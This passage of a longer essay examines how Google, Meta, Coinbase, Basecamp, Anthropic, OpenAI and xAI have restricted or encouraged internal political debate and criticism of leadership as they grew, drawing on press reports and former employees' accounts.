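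That same month, Google issued new guidelines for internal discussion. It told employees that their main responsibility was their work, and that interrupting the day for "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" did not build community. The company also planned a team of moderators and a tool for flagging offensive posts, where employees had once relied mainly on each other to calm arguments.

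American labour law limited how far Google could restrict discussion among its employees. In September 2019, as part of a settlement with the National Labor Relations Board, the company agreed to post a notice reminding employees that they could discuss their working conditions.

Two months later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, made TGIF monthly, limited it to products and business, and moved workplace issues to separate sessions. He complained of a coordinated effort to leak what people said at TGIF. He also said only about a quarter of employees watched in a given week, down from 80% a decade earlier.

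The audience grew by about three-quarters, from 16,000 people to more than 28,000, even though the share of staff attending fell from 80% of 20,000 to a quarter of 114,000. Its questions also became harder to answer, since a question that mattered to one office could bore the rest of the company, and any frank reply might appear in the press that evening.

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shared with Amazon. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day, and the organisers put the eventual total at about 50. They said some of those fired had only been watching, while Google said it had confirmed that each had taken part in the disruption.

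Most employers would discipline staff for occupying an executive's office, which is very different from posting on a mailing list. Pichai's message to staff after the occupation also addressed political debate at work. He praised Google's tradition of open discussion but wrote that the company was a business, and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

Growth probably made Google's debates harder to manage, but growth alone can't explain why the company restricted them when it did. Google had been enormous for a decade before it changed its rules. The restrictions followed three years of national political conflict, staff campaigns against contracts, and leaks. Even so, Google did not silence its staff. Some petitioned or resigned over the Pentagon agreement two years after Pichai's message.

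### Meta's list of topics

In September 2020 Facebook, now Meta, said it would confine political and social debates to designated, moderated parts of its internal network so that employees would not have to encounter them while working.

The Verge reported in May 2022 that Meta had barred employees from discussing abortion on its internal network since 2019. A human resources executive told staff that abortion was the most divisive topic on the network and the one they reported most often. Late in 2022, Meta extended its restrictions to other subjects, including vaccines and gun control.

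A list of banned topics is clearer to employees. Employees at Meta knew that the company would remove a post about abortion, while those at Google had to guess whether a moderator would consider a thread "raging".

An odder exception at Meta let employees talk about abortion privately with a trusted colleague, or in a "listening session" of up to five like-minded people. In the Colorado experiment described earlier, opinions became more extreme under similar conditions. The exception may have comforted people who were upset, but it kept them from hearing colleagues who disagreed.

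Rules meant to prevent quarrels between colleagues can also shield executives from criticism. In January 2025, 404 Media reported that Meta had deleted internal posts criticising the appointment to its board of Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship and a friend of Donald Trump. An employee's opinion of a new director is partly about politics and partly about how the company is run, and Meta's moderators decided which of the two to treat it as.

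Severe criticism could still appear on Meta's internal network when it wasn't about a listed topic. In July 2025 Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who had worked on the company's Llama models, posted an essay there comparing the culture of its 2,000-person AI division to "metastatic cancer". *Meta AI Division Faces Internal Crisis Amid Culture of Fear* (Sharma, 2025) reports that he blamed repeated layoffs and performance reviews for a climate of fear, and wrote that most people did not enjoy working there. Some leaders took the essay seriously. But Blankevoort was already leaving, so he had much less to lose than colleagues facing the next review. If he was right, fear of losing a job discouraged argument in that division more than any list of banned subjects did.

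### Coinbase and Basecamp

Two much smaller companies went further than Google or Meta and became the models for what people now call a no-politics policy. The first was Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. In June 2020, employees asked its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, to publicly support Black Lives Matter, and some walked out when he would not. In September he published *Coinbase is a mission focused company*, citing internal strife at Google and Facebook as something to avoid.

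The second was Basecamp, a maker of project-management software. Its employees had been arguing about a list of customers' names that some staff had found funny. Many of the names were Asian or African, and employees disagreed over whether keeping such a list contributed to racism. In April 2021 Jason Fried, the chief executive, announced the new rule in *Changes at Basecamp*. He also abolished committees, including one that employees had just formed to work on diversity.

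| | Coinbase | Basecamp |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2020 | April 2021 |
| Rule | Staff would not "debate causes or political candidates internally" if unrelated to work | "No more societal and political discussions on our company Basecamp account" |
| Employees | About 1,200 | Fewer than 60 |
| Offer to people who wanted to leave | Four to six months' pay | Three to six months' pay |
| Share who left | 5% (about 60 people) | About a third (about 20 people) |

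The offers were similar, so they don't explain why a much larger proportion of staff left Basecamp than Coinbase. But Coinbase was about to go public, which it did in April 2021, and anyone who left gave up their unvested shares. Basecamp's owners had no plans to sell or list the company.

Coinbase's rule took away a place to discuss national events, while Basecamp's ended a dispute staff were having about their own company's conduct. Many Basecamp employees quit after a bitter all-staff meeting later that week, so some were probably reacting more to the meeting than to the rule.

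Basecamp's experience suggests that growth alone doesn't explain why arguments among staff turn hostile. The company had fewer than 60 employees, and most had presumably dealt with one another for years, yet their argument did not stay civil. Knowing one another well may have made it more personal.

Evidence about later effects is poor, and much of it comes from the people who wrote the rules. Armstrong has said repeatedly that the policy made Coinbase more united and was good for business. The owners of Basecamp (renamed 37signals in 2022) have also defended their policy, and hired people to replace those who left. No outside researcher has compared productivity or staff opinion at either company before and after the change. Coinbase's financial results can't show whether the policy helped, because they depend so heavily on the price of cryptocurrency.

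The policy's larger effect at Coinbase was probably on who applied. The company roughly tripled its staff in 2021, so within about a year most employees had joined after Armstrong published his post. Chinoy and Koenen's experiments with job advertisements suggest that even mild political wording affects which jobs people want, so a well-known ban on political debate should have a larger effect.

Dissent about management continued under the policy. In June 2022 an anonymous petition called for the removal of three Coinbase executives. Armstrong suggested that people with no confidence in the company's leaders should leave, and said its culture was to "praise in public, and criticize in private". Coinbase also stayed active in politics. Armstrong's post had exempted causes related to the company's mission, and in the 2024 elections Coinbase gave tens of millions of dollars to Fairshake, the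 cryptocurrency super PAC.

### Whether a ban on politics helps

The best argument for such a rule is that it helps people in the minority. At a company where nine employees in ten lean the same way, those nine will do most of the talking in an open channel about an election. The tenth can disagree with them openly, or stay out and perhaps make colleagues wonder why. If nobody discusses the election, colleagues can't infer anything from the tenth person's silence. People in the minority can also get on with their work without every thread showing them how outnumbered they are.

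A rule also means executives don't have to take a position on every event in the news. Once a chief executive has condemned one shooting or praised one court ruling, saying nothing about the next one also looks like taking a position.

The best argument against banning political discussion at work is that someone who works for management has to decide what counts as political. Basecamp's owners could end a debate about their company's customer list, and Meta's moderators could remove criticism of a director. A ban also leaves the political mix of the staff unchanged. Employees in a large political majority can still favour one another in hiring and promotion, and the few who disagree with them may find it harder to raise the subject.

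The line between mission and politics is especially hard to draw at an AI company. Coinbase's exemption for mission-related causes covers a limited set of issues, mostly about cryptocurrency regulation. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and wars, elections, unemployment and surveillance all affect whether it does. A narrow rule against political argument would therefore stop arguments about abortion but leave almost every dispute at the AI companies untouched. A rule broad enough to cover the Pentagon contracts would prevent researchers from discussing how people will use their product, and a careful company needs them to discuss that.

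The argument for banning a topic is fairly strong when it has nothing to do with the work. An engineer loses little if the company closes a Slack channel about gun control, since they can discuss gun control almost anywhere else. But they can't discuss an unannounced military contract with friends, because it is confidential. If the company also bans discussion of the contract internally, the engineer can only keep quiet, resign or leak.

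### Arguing with the chief executive at Anthropic

Anthropic has taken almost the opposite approach to Coinbase. Every employee has a "notebook", a personal Slack channel that colleagues can read. Meyer's *Mission as Management* describes people using them to post hopes, fears and stray observations. According to Digital Today, citing an April 2026 Business Insider report, the company's head of growth compared the notebooks to a feed on X and said that staff could learn almost anything by browsing them, including researchers' notebooks.

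He also said he encouraged people to "argue with Dario". After one all-staff meeting, an employee who disagreed with something Dario Amodei had said wrote in Amodei's notebook that he should not have put it that way. A debate followed, and the head of growth thought such exchanges increased trust.

Dario Amodei addresses Anthropic's staff twice a month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*. He brings a document of three or four pages and talks for about an hour, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. Staff call the talks "Dario Vision Quests", a name he at first resisted. He said that a large fraction of the company attended or watched, and that he spends up to 40% of his time on company culture.

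A talk like this scales with the company much more easily than the notebooks do. Amodei needs an hour whether he addresses 40 people or 5,000. If every employee posts one note a day that takes 15 seconds to read, reading them all takes 25 minutes at a company of 100 and nearly 21 hours at a company of 5,000. Staff at the larger company have to choose whom to follow, and if they choose as people do on X, many will mostly read colleagues they already agree with. They could then see less and less disagreement in the notebooks, even if the notebooks remained completely open.

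An executive describing the company on a podcast is also, in effect, advertising it to recruits. A person close to Amodei gave a similar account in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, an August 2026 profile in The Information. The person said you could argue with Amodei on Slack and he would answer "in good faith as a peer". This is some corroboration, but it comes from another friendly source.

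Vendrov is more convincing on this point because he was unhappy at Anthropic. He thought its research strategy didn't make sense and disliked the commercial work, yet he remembers its leaders as very responsive to criticism. He readily admits that his account also has limits. He was a junior employee, he reconstructed the conversations from memory three years later, and he left when the company was less than a tenth of its present size.

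It would be more useful to know how often staff change a decision. In the published example, the employee objected to how Amodei had expressed himself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It cited competition and the lack of regulation. Many of its staff must have cared about this decision, but their discussions have stayed private, so the public can't tell whether they argued fiercely about it in Amodei's notebook, improved the new policy, or hardly objected.

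### Hiring people who agree

Anthropic tries to keep its debates civil partly through hiring. Every applicant has a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Interviewers also ask applicants about a moral quandary they have faced.

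Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the interview has existed since the first day. The question about shares seems to be newer. Two former employees told Axios that the question was not part of the process in their time, and applicants' anonymous posts mention it from 2025. Anthropic apparently began asking it once its shares were worth enough to attract people who cared mainly about money.

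Asking applicants how they would feel if the shares fell to zero may already be losing its value. Bloomberg found that some applicants were paying thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. One person admitted they would be unhappy and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. A coached applicant who felt the same way would know not to say so, and the company would then be rejecting people for their candor.

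Dario Amodei also seems to have become less confident in his colleagues' motives. In February he said that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". By August, according to Axios' source, he was questioning whether this was true of newer employees. The company had grown quickly in those six months, but the first remark was public and the second was apparently private, so the different audiences may partly explain the change.

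### What Anthropic's staff treat as obvious

People who argue constantly can still agree on nearly everything important. In passages quoted by Slashdot, the *Washington Post* described beliefs that people at Anthropic treated as obvious, including that AI superior to humans was inevitable and that the United States must limit China's AI development. A hiring manager there texted an unsuccessful applicant that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Palazzolo writes in *The Cult of Anthropic* that some researchers call the company's workforce "cultish", and judges it perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any AI developer's.

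Competitors have an obvious reason to use that word, and the hiring manager may have been joking. Former employees give a better idea of how agreement works day to day. Vendrov kept feeling that the company was not doing what mattered, but, as he put it, he "can't win any of the arguments". Nobody told him to be quiet, but his colleagues were brilliant and argued well, and he attributed his doubts to his own weakness for grand theories. He concluded that he needed better evidence and should work harder.

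Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left in late summer 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh still believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But if everyone thinks their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they can justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead. Zarkesh says the company's leaders were at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually thought it desirable to push forward.

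In the three months after leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, and they changed Zarkesh's views more than expected. Few people leave Anthropic, so few of its staff have had that experience. Zarkesh's account fits the research on like-minded groups discussed earlier, but someone who has just quit also has a motive to justify the decision and may seek out people who support it.

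A company founded to make AI safe can reasonably prefer people who think AI is dangerous, so shared assumptions aren't necessarily a fault. The accepted range of opinion is also broad in some directions. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks could say publicly that AI might kill everyone and that their employer, Anthropic, had no adequate plan. It seems harder for staff to say that the danger is exaggerated or that Anthropic's existence makes it worse.

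Growth may be widening that range against the leaders' wishes. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety first. Critics who call the company a cult and critics who say it is losing its founding beliefs could both be right about different employees, if a core of early staff still holds the old assumptions and thousands of recent arrivals don't. An employee who thinks AI safety is overrated might then find more colleagues at lunch who agree than Vendrov's teammate did.

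### OpenAI after the small lab

OpenAI's early researchers shared their work in companywide Slack channels and kept their code in a single repository they could all open. The company's safety staff began to restrict this openness while OpenAI was still small. According to the August profile, the research reviews and private channels that Amodei introduced as head of safety caused tension with people outside his circle. One former leader said the safety team "felt like a priesthood".

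OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, a year after it released ChatGPT, and roughly 4,500 by July 2026. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build its coding agent, described the middle of this growth in his essay *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). The company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined. When he left about a year later, it had more than 3,000, and about 70% of them had joined after him. Almost all communication still went through Slack, and senior executives regularly joined in.

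French-Owen also found the company very secretive. He couldn't tell others in detail what he was working on, and the company divided Slack into several workspaces with different permissions. Teams differed so much in pace and habits that he thought no single account could describe what working there was like. He left on good terms and liked the place, so his remarks about secrecy are probably more reliable than his praise.

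Departing safety researchers have been harsher. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team responsible for controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had lost an argument over resources, and someone who got those resources might describe the same years differently. But his complaint is specific to the larger company OpenAI had become, since a small research lab has few products to put ahead of safety.

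OpenAI employees have continued to criticise the company in public. In October 2025, after the company subpoenaed nonprofits that opposed its plans, Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that this "doesn't seem great". He began the post by saying it was possibly a risk to his whole career. He kept his job, but his worry suggests that even a senior employee could not tell how much public criticism the company would accept. The following year, staff confronted executives over Leading the Future, and Greg Brockman apologised to them for the distraction.

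OpenAI seems to have restricted information while leaving employees largely free to express opinions. An employee can say that the president's politics are harmful, but may not know what another team is training. The dismissals of October 2026 also concerned information, at least by the company's account. This combination makes criticism less useful, because employees can't point out errors in test results they haven't seen. Anthropic, by contrast, appears to use its notebooks to spread information widely among people who share more assumptions.

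### xAI

Everyone at xAI knows the politics of its owner, Elon Musk, because he is a major Republican donor and posts his views daily on X, which belongs to the same group of companies. In theory this should discourage Democrats from joining or speaking up, and it might make Republicans more comfortable than they would be elsewhere in the industry.

There is almost no evidence about how politics affects staff at xAI. No survey or detailed account of political discussion inside the company is public, and its staff barely appear in the donation records. Six of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, but people also leave AI start-ups because of exhaustion, better offers or quarrels over strategy, and none of the six is known to have blamed Musk's politics.

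The best-documented dispute over speech at xAI was about a product. In February 2025, xAI employee Benjamin De Kraker said the company had told him to delete a post on X or lose his job. He had ranked Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below some of OpenAI's models in the post. He resigned. xAI may have objected more to his mentioning an unreleased model than to the low ranking, and other AI companies might have objected too.

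Musk's record at his other companies is clearer. Digital Today lists him among executives who encourage people to speak up, because he told Tesla's staff in 2018 that communication should take the shortest path instead of going through the chain of command. But in June 2022 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, fired several employees involved in an open letter that called his public behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". The company's president described the letter as "overreaching activism". Musk seems to welcome blunt talk about rockets and cars but not criticism of himself. xAI's staff could reasonably draw the same conclusion, but nobody has shown that they have.

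### What lasts past several thousand staff

Regular talks by the chief executive have lasted as companies grew. Google held its weekly meetings for about two decades, and Amodei was still giving his talks when Anthropic passed 5,000 employees. Google staff could ask questions freely for nearly as long as the meetings lasted, but executives cut this back when leaks and political conflict had made frank answers risky.

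Written discussion open to everyone has also survived at a large scale. Tens of thousands of people argued on Google's mailing lists for years, though with hostility that the 2019 guidelines were supposed to reduce. Anthropic's notebooks have a much shorter record at a large scale, since the company had only 2,500 employees in February. Its executives can truthfully say the practice works at 5,000, but it has been tested at that size for only a few months at most.

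Staff at AI companies have been losing easy access to their colleagues' work. This began early at OpenAI, and Google's staff learned of the Pentagon agreement only shortly before the company signed it. Every AI company has a strong security reason to restrict access, and Anthropic, whose chief executive introduced private channels at OpenAI, is unlikely to be careless about security.

Anthropic's flotation adds a legal reason to tell staff less. Employees who know something important about a listed company may not trade its shares until the information is public. If Amodei tells 5,000 people about an unannounced deal or a disappointing model, they all become insiders. He can restrict when they may sell, or he can leave such things out of his talks, which would make them more like the "corpo speak" he says he avoids.

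Open argument can survive a company going public, as it did at Google. At the end of 2005, a little over a year after listing, Google had about 5,700 employees, and its founders still answered staff questions every week. But its business then was selling advertisements beside search results, and its executives did not yet have to explain to staff why the Pentagon was a customer.
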